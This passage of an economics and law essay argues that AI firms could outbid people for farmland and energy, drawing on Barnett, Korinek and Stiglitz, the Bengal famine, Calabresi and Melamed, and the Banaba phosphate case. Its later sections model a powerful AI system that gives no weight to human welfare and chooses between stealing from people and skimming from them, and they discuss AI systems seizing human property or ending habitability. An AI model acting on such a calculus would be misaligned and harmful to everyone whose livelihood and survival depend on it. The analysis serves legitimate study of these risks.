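Farmers have turned down offers of as much as $120,000 an acre from data-centre developers (GlobeSt, *Some farmers are rejecting massive data center buyouts*, 2026). That is about 20 times the average value of American cropland, which is $6,020 an acre (USDA, *Land Values 2026 Summary*, 2026). The median price of data-centre land in Northern Virginia is $2.8 million an acre (Mauro, *Where value is created in data center land*, 2026).

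The yearly rents in the table are 2.5% of these purchase prices, roughly what Illinois farmland returns to its owners. Developers would probably want a higher return, which would make the last two rows worse for farming. The last column is based on ten bushels of corn having about as many calories as one person eats in a year.

| Use of the land | Yearly rent per acre | Corn price at which farming can match it | Cost of a year's calories |
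|---|---|---|---|
| Corn at present | $384 | $4.54 | $45 |
| Solar lease | $1,500 | $9.25 | $93 |
| Data centre at $120,000 an acre | $3,000 | $15.58 | $156 |
| Data centre at $2.8 million an acre | $70,000 | $298 | $2,980 |

Doubling the price of corn wouldn't starve anyone in a rich country. Most American corn feeds animals or becomes fuel, so people could cut back on both before anyone went short of calories. But the cuts would have to come from the people who buy the beef and fuel, and they can outbid the poor. Someone with $200 a year for food couldn't buy ten bushels of corn once farmland rents passed about $4,000 an acre. With $1,000, she could keep eating until rents reached about $23,000.

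These rents are far from typical. American cropland rents for an average of $160 an acre, according to Farm Policy News' *US cropland tops $6,000 per acre for first time in 2026* (2026). Solar companies want land near power lines, and if they covered much more of it with panels, electricity would get cheaper and they would offer less rent. Prices for data-centre land depend even less on the soil. Mauro finds that they depend mainly on how much power the local utility has committed to a site, and that land in poorly served markets can sell for as little as $28,000 an acre.

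Ordinary farmland would fetch such prices only if the AI economy's demand for space and power grew enormously. Developers could then afford to bid very high, because land makes up only 7% of the cost of building a data centre, even before counting the chips, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. If land prices rose tenfold, the building would cost 63% more, but corn would have to sell for about $19 a bushel, more than four times its present price, to cover the higher land cost.

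Food made from electricity might limit the damage. Solar panels capture about 25 times as much sunlight as crops do, so if a factory could turn a fifth of the panels' electricity into food, an acre of panels would feed five times as many people as an acre of crops. People would then have to outbid AI firms for electricity, but they would need less land.

### Wages that don't buy food

People who live on wages could be squeezed from both sides, since AI may lower their pay while it raises the price of land. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, explains how with a standard model of the economy:

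Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

Y is total output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. Workers earn what one more unit of labour would add to output. AI that can do every job adds to L just as more workers would. Firms can also build more K, but the amount of land is fixed.

If labour and capital both grow by a factor of k, wages change by a factor of k⁻ᶜ, where c is land's exponent. If c is 0.1 and labour and capital grow a thousandfold, wages halve. Doubling A would restore them, which seems a modest improvement in technology for an economy that grows a thousandfold.

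Barnett thinks technology may well keep wages up for many years. But it can't improve forever. If productivity grew 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, the fixed supply of land and energy pulls wages down. Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to survive, within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

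Barnett argues that people could keep their jobs but might not earn enough to buy food. Jobs could remain because, as economists often argue, people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning the work at which they are least outclassed. In the past, if wages fell below subsistence, workers died and the shortage of labour pushed wages up again. AI workers would prevent that recovery because they can keep working for the price of their electricity.

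For food, the wage matters less than how much land it can rent. In Barnett's model, that comes to

wage / rent per acre = (a/c) · (W/L)

A drops out of the equation because better technology raises wages and rents by the same proportion, so it doesn't help a worker rent more land. If labour grows a thousandfold, her wage rents a thousandth as much land as before, even if the wage hasn't fallen.

An American who earns $40,000 a year could now rent 104 acres of the best Illinois farmland, enough to grow corn for about 2,500 people. If the supply of labour grew 2,500-fold, she could rent only enough to feed herself, with no money left for seed or a home. Someone who earns $2,000 a year would reach that point after 120-fold growth. If the supply of labour doubled every year, the American would reach it in about eleven years and the lower earner in about seven.

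Better farming would delay this, since doubling the yield would double the number of people each acre could feed. Moving industry into space would also help, because the AI economy in the model has only Earth's land to use.

Barnett's estimates cover wages, not welfare. People could live well on dividends, government support or charity even if their work earned them almost nothing, and Barnett is broadly optimistic that they will. But those incomes would have to keep up with the price of food, and people might lose their property by force.

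### Competing with machines for fixed resources

Korinek and Stiglitz start from a similar model, in which output is F(K, H + M), where K is capital, H is human labour and M is machine labour. Because H and M are added together, a machine can replace a person in any job. Each machine that firms add produces enough to cover its own wage. Other workers' pay falls, and the owners of capital gain exactly what those workers lose.

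The effect on wages then depends on whether firms can produce more of everything else they need. If they can, they build more capital to go with the extra labour, and wages can return to their old level. If they need something in fixed supply, such as land, real wages fall and the owners of the fixed resource collect all the gains. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) adds that wages start to fall at an earlier stage of automation when a resource is fixed.

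Korinek and Stiglitz also consider AI systems that no human owns. These compete with people for resources, as Thomas Malthus thought in 1798 that a growing human population would compete for food. AI systems get steadily better at turning energy, silicon and aluminium into more AI systems, while a person needs about as much food and space as ever. At first, people gain because they have little use for silicon and can buy what the machines make. Later, AI systems bid up the prices of land and energy beyond what people can afford.

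But Korinek and Stiglitz don't think people would necessarily starve. The population would shrink if enough couples decided they couldn't afford the space and education they wanted for their children. That seems more plausible than Critch and Tsimerman's ending, at least in countries where governments still feed the poor. It might also be harder to stop, because nothing would obviously go wrong in any single year.

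### The Bengal famine of 1943

The famine of 1943 and its aftermath killed between two and three million people in Bengal, then a province of British India. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that a lack of food couldn't explain the famine. He estimated that Bengal had only about 5% less food in 1943 than its average for the previous five years, and 13% more than in 1941, when there was no famine.

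Sen argued that some groups could no longer pay for rice because others could pay more. The British were spending heavily on the war with Japan, which put money in the hands of soldiers, builders and factory workers around Calcutta. The wholesale price of rice in the city rose from about 14 rupees a maund (37 kilograms) in December 1942 to 37 rupees the following August. Farm labourers' wages rose far less. Fishermen, barbers and craftsmen suffered too, partly because their customers were spending all they had on food.

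Peasants who grew their own rice, and sharecroppers who were paid in rice, did much better than labourers who were paid in cash. The government and large employers supplied cheap rice to many workers in Calcutta, and most of the people who died in the city's streets had come from the countryside.

Several scholars think that Sen underestimated the shortage. The economist Peter Bowbrick argued in 1986 that Sen had relied on very poor crop statistics and misread them. In 2003 the historian Mark Tauger cited a fungal disease that attacked the winter rice crop of 1942, and records from two research stations where the yields of many varieties had collapsed. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda also finds a real shortage, and puts much of the blame on officials who gave the war priority over bringing in food.

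The critics have a strong case about the harvest, since Sen's 5% estimate depends on figures that nobody trusted much even then. But a smaller harvest doesn't explain why labourers died while factory workers had food. Sen's account of who went hungry fits a large shortage as well as a small one.

An AI economy that took over farmland would cause both problems at once, by reducing the harvest and bringing in richer bidders for the land. It might do so more slowly than in Bengal, where rice prices nearly tripled in eight months. Solar panels would take years to cover a country's fields, which would give a competent government time to act.

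### Owners who keep their land

The best counterargument is that higher land prices make landowners richer, and many landowners are people. An owner who eats what she grows is safe from any rise in food prices, because she gains as a seller whatever she loses as a buyer. An acre of the best farmland can grow enough corn to meet the basic calorie needs of about 24 people, so a family of four would need only a sixth of an acre.

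Owners can also refuse to sell. GlobeSt reports that one farmer, Huddleston, told the men who came to buy her land for a data centre, "You don't have enough to buy me out." Others refused even when developers invited them to name their price. But Tom's Hardware's *Ex-farm bureau chief invites AI data center developers to buy his land* describes an owner who wants to sell, a former president of the Missouri Farm Bureau. He argues that if one community blocks a project, willing neighbours will take it.

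A refusal like Huddleston's may also last only until the owner dies. Worrell and colleagues found that 64% of Illinois farmland sellers in the first half of 2026 were settling an estate, and only 8% were farmers. Heirs who live in a city may not want to farm and may need the money.

In Bengal, landowners sold because they were hungry. A survey led by the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis found that about a quarter of the families with rice land sold or mortgaged at least some of it during the famine. The land protected them from high rice prices only while they could afford to keep it.

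For this reason, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that limits on people's ability to sell land to AI systems may be necessary, which would create a kind of human "reservation". They expect people to be tempted to sell because AI systems may be more patient, and because they may earn more from the land and so offer more for it than any human buyer. For energy, which people use up, Korinek and Stiglitz would give everyone a permanent right to a yearly supply, or an income that rises with the price of energy.

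The rule resembles Growiec and colleagues' ban on selling basic capital and has the same drawback: an owner who urgently needed money could get it only from other people. It also depends on AI systems respecting property, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that people who had lost their economic role might be too weak to make them do so.

### People without land

The reply applies to landowners, but most people own no farmland. AgriNews' *Economic Pulse* (2026) points out that rising land values give owners more equity but make it more expensive to buy, rent or expand a farm. A young farmer who rents all her fields faces higher costs without gaining any equity, and so does a city wage earner who rents a flat.

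Human landowners wouldn't have to grow food for these people either. Once the owners had fed themselves, they would earn more by renting the rest of their land to AI firms, unless the landless could match the rent. A law that required farmland to be owned by humans would change who collected the rent without lowering the price of food. To protect people without land, it would also have to reserve enough land for food crops or give the landless money to buy food.

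Owning shares in AI firms would help people pay for food and land, because the firms' profits might rise along with rents, but a few people hold most of those shares now.

### Taxing land

A land tax could supply the money. Most taxes discourage people from producing whatever is taxed, but landowners can't respond to a land tax by making less land. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore argue that governments could tax the rent and share out the revenue without shrinking the economy, so that AI could leave everyone better off. *Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*, a commentary by followers of the 19th-century land reformer Henry George, welcomes this as an old Georgist idea applied to machines.

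If governments divided the revenue from a land tax equally among everyone, the payments would rise along with rents. The world has about half an acre of cropland per person, so a tax that took all the rent from it would let each person rent half an acre, however high AI firms bid. A 20% tax would cover the rent on a tenth of an acre, which is enough to grow one person's basic calories if an average acre yields 100 bushels. People would still have to pay for seed, machinery and transport.

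The tax would make it harder for owners to keep their own land for food, because it would depend on what the land could earn rather than what they grew there. At 20%, an owner whose field could fetch $1,500 an acre from a solar company would owe $300 an acre, most of the $384 she gets from a corn farmer. On land worth $70,000 a year to a data centre, she would owe $14,000, many times the value of the crop. She would have to sell or lease the land and buy food grown somewhere else. Exempting farms would let her stay but leave less money for people who own nothing.

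The payments would also have to cross borders. A country whose land AI firms didn't want would collect little from its own tax, while its people paid the world price for food. Governments would also have to decide who counts as a citizen, because if a trillion AI systems drew the same payment as people did, even a 100% tax would give each person only enough to rent the land needed to grow about two weeks' food a year.

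## Choose how the right is protected and test whether it would hold

A richer party could still buy or take people's right to a habitable Earth, depending on how the law protects it. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes three ways to protect a right. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right has to buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy it without the holder's consent if they pay damages set by a court. Under an inalienability rule, the holder can't sell it.

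One possession can fall under all three. A homeowner can turn down a neighbour's offer, has to accept the official price if the government needs her land for a road, and can't make a valid sale while drunk.

The earlier examples in which humans held the right assumed a property rule. Under that rule, people with nowhere else to go refuse every offer. The government has to stop anyone from taking the right, but it doesn't have to work out what a habitable Earth is worth. But a few hold-outs can block a deal that would benefit everyone, which Calabresi and Melamed see as a common reason for using a liability rule instead.

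They also point out that a liability rule can protect the polluter. Victims may then stop the pollution if they pay the polluter a court's estimate of its loss. This could help people who had to buy habitability from firms that bluffed. In an earlier example, firms that stood to gain $50 trillion demanded $90 trillion. If a court had set the price at $50 trillion, people could have paid it and lived. But if the firms stood to gain $500 trillion, people could not pay the court's price, because they would still have only $80 trillion to spare.

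### The cement plant near Albany

The best-known American case on liability rules and pollution is the New York Court of Appeals' *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970). Dirt, smoke and vibration from a large cement plant had damaged the land of seven neighbours, who asked the court to stop the pollution. New York courts had long granted such requests whatever they cost the polluter. In one earlier case, the court ordered a pulp mill worth more than $1 million to stop polluting a stream, although the harm to the farm downstream was only about $100 a year.

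This time the Court of Appeals changed the rule. The trial court had put the permanent damage to all seven properties at $185,000, while the company had invested more than $45 million in the plant and employed over 300 people there. The Court of Appeals ordered an injunction against the plant that would end as soon as the company paid the damages.

Under the old rule, the neighbours could have asked for far more than $185,000, because the company would have lost its plant if they refused. The majority thought the damages were fair, since they covered the whole loss to the neighbours' property and nobody yet knew how to make cement without the dust. Judge Jasen wrote in dissent that the court was "licensing a continuing wrong" and that the company would have no reason to clean up once it had paid. He would have given it 18 months to fix the problem or stop.

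The lower courts in *Boomer* had refused to close the plant because closing it would cost so much more than the harm it did. Applying that reasoning to habitability would be dangerous, because stopping the AI economy would cost more as it grew, and the case for letting it pay damages instead would seem stronger each year. The payment in *Boomer* also bound later buyers of the land. If one generation accepted damages for habitability, its descendants might likewise have no claim.

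But the majority was ruling on damage to land, and it left public health agencies free to act against the plant. So a judge could accept the decision and still refuse to let a company pay for the right to kill its neighbours.

### What the damages would come to

A court could base the damages on the value of a statistical life, the fixed amount that government agencies put on each life. At Jones's figure of $10 million, the total is the same $80,000 trillion as before, about 700 years of the world's present output.

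Most published values are lower for poorer people, who can pay less to avoid a risk. In 2017 the economists Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman estimated average values for countries at four levels of income. Applied to rough current populations, their figures give a much smaller total:

| Countries | People | Value of one life | Damages if everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 1.4 billion | $6.4 million | $8,960 trillion |
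| Upper-middle income | 2.8 billion | $1.2 million | $3,360 trillion |
| Lower-middle income | 3.1 billion | $420,000 | $1,302 trillion |
| Low income | 0.7 billion | $107,000 | $75 trillion |
| World | 8 billion | | $13,697 trillion |

Either sum would stop firms that stood to gain $500 trillion, but their gain might grow:

| Firms' gain from ending habitability | Years to reach it at 10% growth | Years at 30% growth | Worth paying $10 million a life? | Worth paying damages based on income? |
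|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 trillion | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| $5,000 trillion | 24 | 9 | No | No |
| $20,000 trillion | 39 | 14 | No | Yes |
| $100,000 trillion | 56 | 20 | Yes | Yes |

Damages based on income would rise if people got richer. If human incomes grew by 5% a year and the firms' gain by 10%, the firms' gain would take 71 years to exceed those damages instead of 35. The liability rule would still only delay the firms, whereas a property rule would stop them for as long as people had nowhere else to go.

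The firms might not have to wait if they could harm poor people separately. Suppose they could gain $500 trillion by making only the poorest countries uninhabitable. They would owe $75 trillion in damages and keep $425 trillion. They would owe $4,480 trillion for doing the same to an equal number of people in rich countries, so they would leave those countries alone. A court could prevent this by valuing every life equally. At $10 million a life, the damages for the poorest countries would be $7,000 trillion.

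Courts usually award damages for a death to the victim's family, but here no family would be left to collect them. The firms would have to pay in advance, and the money would help only if it could buy a replacement habitat. In the earlier example, a habitat for everyone cost $300 trillion, or $37,500 each, so even a person whose life the court valued at $107,000 could afford a place. If the court awarded lost earnings instead, a worker earning $500 a year would receive $20,000 for 40 years of wages and couldn't afford a place.

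Calabresi and Melamed also ask why the law doesn't let a robber keep what he takes if he pays for it. They answer that a court can only guess what the thing was worth to its owner, so a robber who pays the court's estimate hasn't shown that he values it more than the owner does. They would therefore set his penalty above the value of what he took, to discourage people from turning every property rule into a liability rule. They accept liability rules for car accidents because drivers can't negotiate beforehand with everyone they might hit.

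Ending habitability would kill people, and Calabresi and Melamed think a court has even less business setting a price on bodily integrity than on property. This weighs against protecting habitability through damages. The main consideration in favor of damages is that AI firms couldn't easily negotiate with 8 billion people, even though they would know in advance that they were going to harm everyone. On its own, that might justify damages.

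### Forbidding the sale

A ban on selling the right to a habitable Earth would stop people from giving it up at any price, and firms from buying it one share at a time for an eighth of a cent each. Calabresi and Melamed give several grounds for such bans that fit habitability well. For example, a landowner who sells to a polluter also harms the neighbours. If there are so many neighbours that no buyer could afford the damages, calculating them is a waste of effort, and the law may as well forbid the sale. They add that people may object to a sale because later generations could inherit an environment they are powerless to repair.

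People may also want to protect themselves from their own future decisions. Someone who would never sell habitability today might sell it if she were hungry, as the families in Bengal sold their rice land.

A ban blocks good deals as well as bad ones. In the example with a replacement habitat, the two sides would give up a surplus of $200 trillion. A poor person who would gladly swap her share of Earth for a place in a safe city with good hospitals might lose the most. Calabresi and Melamed warn that a ban can benefit people other than those it is supposed to protect. A ban on water pollution might eliminate a town's jobs while mainly preserving the beaches for rich visitors.

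| Rule | Firms gain $500 trillion, no replacement | Firms gain $100,000 trillion, no replacement | Firms gain $500 trillion, replacement costs $300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property rule | Earth stays habitable | Earth stays habitable | People sell and move, unless hold-outs block the deal |
| Liability rule at $10 million a life | Earth stays habitable | Firms pay and everyone dies | Same as under the property rule, since damages cost more than a deal |
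| Inalienability rule | Earth stays habitable | Earth stays habitable | People stay on Earth and both sides miss a good deal |

As a compromise, the law could set conditions for a valid sale, which Calabresi and Melamed count as a form of inalienability. It could forbid sales for cash but allow an exchange for a finished habitat that had a place for everyone and had kept people alive for decades. This would protect people almost as well as a complete ban, and they would give up much less.

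### Why a stronger party might keep to the rules

These rules all need someone to enforce them. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a small man, Taney, who owns a cabbage patch, and a bigger man, Marshall, who wants a cabbage. Marshall will take one unless the state stops him. Without a state, they write, "might makes right". An AI economy much richer than humanity might also be stronger than any human government, and then the rules would hold only if the AIs had their own reasons to follow them.

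Thompson (2026) models those reasons in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. In the model, an AI system gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson works through four situations in which people are progressively weaker.

In the mildest case, a government can still punish theft, for example by limiting the AI system's electricity or computing power. It will do so only if people would lose less by punishing the theft than by tolerating it. If the threat is believable and the penalty severe enough, the AI system buys the zinc even though it doesn't care about people, because it would lose more from being punished than from paying.

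Next, the AI system is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control the neighbouring areas. If it steals everything, some people flee and take their work with them. It can avoid this by skimming, which means taking only as much as people will tolerate. Let S be what it gets in the year it steals everything, s what it gets in each later year, and T what it gets each year by skimming. Let δ be the value it puts today on one unit of zinc next year. It skims if

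δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right side is what the AI system gains this year by stealing, and the left side reflects what it loses later. Suppose it could steal 100 units now and 10 in each later year, or skim 30 every year. It will skim if δ is at least 0.78, so a system that values next year's zinc at 90% of this year's (δ = 0.9) will leave people with something.

Thompson then considers the case with no rivals, where people can't leave. The same condition applies, for a different reason. People who lose everything have little reason to produce more zinc, so a patient ruler takes a share each year and leaves them enough to keep working. This idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why a settled autocrat may treat people better than a roving bandit. Thompson expects AI systems to be patient because they have no natural lifespan. He warns that training them to care only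 about the short term, as some safety researchers have proposed, could make a powerful one more likely to plunder.

In the worst situation, the AI system has only one chance to take anything, so stealing wouldn't reduce its future income from people. People can respond by producing only what they need to survive. The AI system can't steal zinc they haven't produced, but it can pay them in advance to produce more. If ignoring people is worth 8 to it and buying their zinc is worth 10 a little later, it will pay as long as the later 10 is worth at least 8 to it today. Thompson borrows this argument from Peter Leeson's work on bandits and traders in west central Africa before colonial rule.

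Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people can't punish the AI system, they can't leave, and it is impatient.

### When land is worth more than people's work

The model gives good reasons to doubt that a powerful AI system would automatically steal everything. But it is about zinc, and each protection is weaker for habitability. Punishment comes after the theft, when nobody would be alive to carry it out. People could require firms to deposit a large bond in advance of doing anything dangerous, but firms too strong to punish could refuse. Moving to a rival's territory would help people who had lost their farmland, but not if the whole atmosphere became unbreathable. People also can't withhold land, air or water as they can withhold work, because these resources already exist.

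That leaves the ruler's interest in what people produce. Thompson argues that even an AI system better than humans at everything would gain by letting them mine zinc, because it could spend its own time on harder work such as interstellar engineering. Economists use this principle, called comparative advantage, to explain why a country can gain from trade with a less productive one.

Yudkowsky accepts that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything, but he denies that this principle protects people. In his example of such a trade, Freedonia can make 10 hot dogs in 6 hours or 15 buns in 4, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they get the same food in 25 and 45 hours.

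The calculation assumes that Sylvania will continue to exist. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, but if Freedonia could save two by taking Sylvania's land, it would do better to take the land. Yudkowsky compares people to horses after the invention of the car. Horses could still pull carts, but their work wasn't always worth the hay they ate. Likewise, he argues, human labour needn't be worth more to an AI system than the land and sunlight people use.

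Thompson's own condition shows how much this matters. Suppose that once people are gone, the AI system can earn R a year from their land, and put R in place of s:

δ(S − R) ≥ S − T

If R is at least as large as T, no value of δ below 1 satisfies this. In the zinc example, the AI system skims 30 a year, so people lose its protection as soon as their land would earn 30 a year without them. If the land would earn more than that, patience makes things worse, because a patient AI system gives more weight to future years of extra income. Catastrophe would then not require Thompson's third condition.

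Today, people's work is worth far more than their land. World output is about $14,000 a year per person, while each person's half-acre share of cropland would earn about $750 a year at the rate of a good Illinois solar lease. A ruler who had to choose between the people and the land would keep the people. But that could change if machines did the same work more cheaply and land became more valuable, as Barnett expects. Thompson's argument is therefore most convincing while AI systems still depend on human workers, but the AI economy that threatens habitability no longer depends on them.

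Thompson considers an AI system that needs nothing from people. He expects it to have little reason to steal, though it might cause serious harm as a side effect. People could then pay it to stop, and he argues that the greater the harm, the more reason they would have to find the money. But wanting to live doesn't give people more money to offer, and an AI system strong enough to ignore the law could take their money without giving anything in return.

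### Why AI firms might protect human property

People who owned a large part of the economy would have more to offer than their work, but property may not protect them for long either. Europe's landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power, but lost most of both over the next two centuries. Factories and railways grew fastest, while many landowners kept their money in land. Humans could make the same mistake, especially if the best investments were new AI firms that outsiders didn't understand.

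Owners also depend on managers who know more than they do. If AI systems ran every company, humans might still legally own the shares but have little idea what the companies were doing. Even if they noticed that a company was using up their water, they would need other AI systems to explain the problem and help them stop the company.

Many aristocratic families stayed rich, which makes the comparison less worrying. They usually lost power relative to industrialists, who were making new fortunes. People could likewise live comfortably on a tiny share of a huge economy if nobody took what they had. The families that lost their land to revolutions and land reform are a better parallel for the danger to habitability.

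The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that AI systems would have a selfish reason not to take human property. They would need secure property and enforceable contracts to trade with one another. If they seized what humans owned, each might worry that the others would take its property next. Hanson compares humans to today's retirees, who own a great deal and no longer work. Younger people could outvote or overpower retirees but rarely try to take their savings, partly because the same laws protect everyone.

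This is probably the best reason to expect an AI economy to respect human property. It is strongest if humans and AI systems own shares in the same companies and use the same courts, because robbing humans would then be hard to do without damaging the system for everyone. It is weaker if AI systems can easily agree on a rule that protects only themselves. Retirees also have children who care about them and who have a reason to protect the old because they expect to grow old themselves. AI firms don't have a similar reason to protect humans, since they don't expect to become human.

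### The island of Banaba

Banaba (Ocean Island), about 160 miles east of Nauru, had some 500 inhabitants when a British company found phosphate there in 1900. That May, the company agreed to pay them £50 a year for the exclusive right to mine all of it, according to Hansard (1909), the record of the British Parliament. By 1908 the company was exporting 210,000 tons a year and had also started paying individual landowners, but the payments still came to little more than a penny a ton.

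The islanders soon began to refuse. ANU's *Not drowning, fighting* (2021) quotes a 1912 newspaper report in which they asked what they should do when the steamers had taken all their habitable land. In 1913 the company promised to replant mined-out land with coconuts and other food trees wherever possible.

In 1920, Britain, Australia and New Zealand bought the business and ran it through the same British Phosphate Commissioners who mined Nauru. Bernard Braine, a member of parliament who led a campaign for the islanders, gave a long account of what followed (Hansard, 1979). When the Commissioners asked for more land, the Banabans refused, then said they would want £5,000 an acre instead of the £150 on offer. The phosphate from an acre brought in about £40,000, and Britain's high commissioner for the region thought the demand reasonable.

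The local British official, Arthur Grimble, offered £150 an acre and a royalty of 10½ pence a ton. By Braine's figures, the offer comes to about £1,400 an acre, or 3.5% of the proceeds. Grimble said a higher royalty would make the phosphate too expensive to sell, although Australia was paying far less than it would have elsewhere. In 1928 he warned the islanders, "Your lands will be compulsorily acquired for the Empire" (NZ Herald).

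When the islanders still refused to sell, Britain authorised a new law that allowed compulsory purchase, and in 1931 it used the law to take 150 acres. Their right to refuse had become a right to compensation. When they later questioned an official about this, according to *Correspondence and papers on Banaban affairs*, he told them that the government had acquired the land and set the royalties as the law required, which was true under the new law.

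Britain, Australia and New Zealand respected one another's property throughout. They divided the business 42%, 42% and 16%, and according to Braine they paid the company's former owners many times what those owners had invested. The three governments could take the Banabans' land without making one another's shares less secure, so the case is evidence against relying too heavily on Hanson's argument.

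Thompson's patient ruler wouldn't have protected the Banabans either. The Commissioners were patient, since they planned to mine for decades. But they wanted the ground and could bring in workers from other islands, so they had little reason to care what the Banabans produced.

Japan occupied Banaba in 1942 and moved most of the islanders away. After the war, Britain took the survivors to Rabi, a Fijian island it had bought with the islanders' phosphate money. DevNet (2026) describes this as a forced relocation. The war had left Banaba uninhabitable, so no one could have returned immediately. But Braine says that while officials were telling the Banabans they would have to live there in tents, the Commissioners were preparing permanent housing for new mine workers.

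In 1947, less than a year and a half after reaching Rabi, the Banabans signed away nearly all the remaining phosphate. They had no independent advice, and the high commissioner had forbidden their official adviser to help them. They consented, as a property rule requires, but they had lost their home and didn't know what the phosphate was worth.

They eventually sued. The case lasted more than 200 days in court, and the judge, Robert Megarry, visited the island. In his judgment of November and December 1976 (Law Reports, 1977), he criticised Britain's conduct in 1947 but rejected the claims against the Crown. He reasoned that the word "trust" in an official document might mean only a duty of government, which no court could enforce (The Times, 1976). The islanders did win damages from the Commissioners for failing to replant some of the land.

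In May 1977 the British foreign secretary, David Owen, offered the Banabans A$10 million from the three governments if they dropped their appeal. He told Parliament that the payment was neither compensation nor an admission of liability (Hansard (1977)). He said the Banabans had received over A$7.5 million from phosphate in the previous three years and saved none of it. Braine calculated that the three countries had gained £172 million in 1979 money, and that the Banabans would get less than £9 million from all the settlements and aid on offer.

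The Banabans fared better than people would on an uninhabitable Earth. They had somewhere else to live, and members of parliament, judges and newspapers in Britain cared enough to take up their case. This support helped them get some money but came too late to save the island. By the time mining ended in 1979, it had removed about 22 million tonnes of phosphate and degraded roughly 90% of the land.

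In 2023 an Australian company, Centrex, wanted to explore Banaba for more phosphate. The administrator of the Banabans' council on Rabi signed an agreement with the company, but InDaily's *SA miner’s Pacific plans ‘on hold’ as islanders fight back* (2023) reports that he suspended it after the traditional landowners objected. A petition against any further mining gathered 624 signatures.
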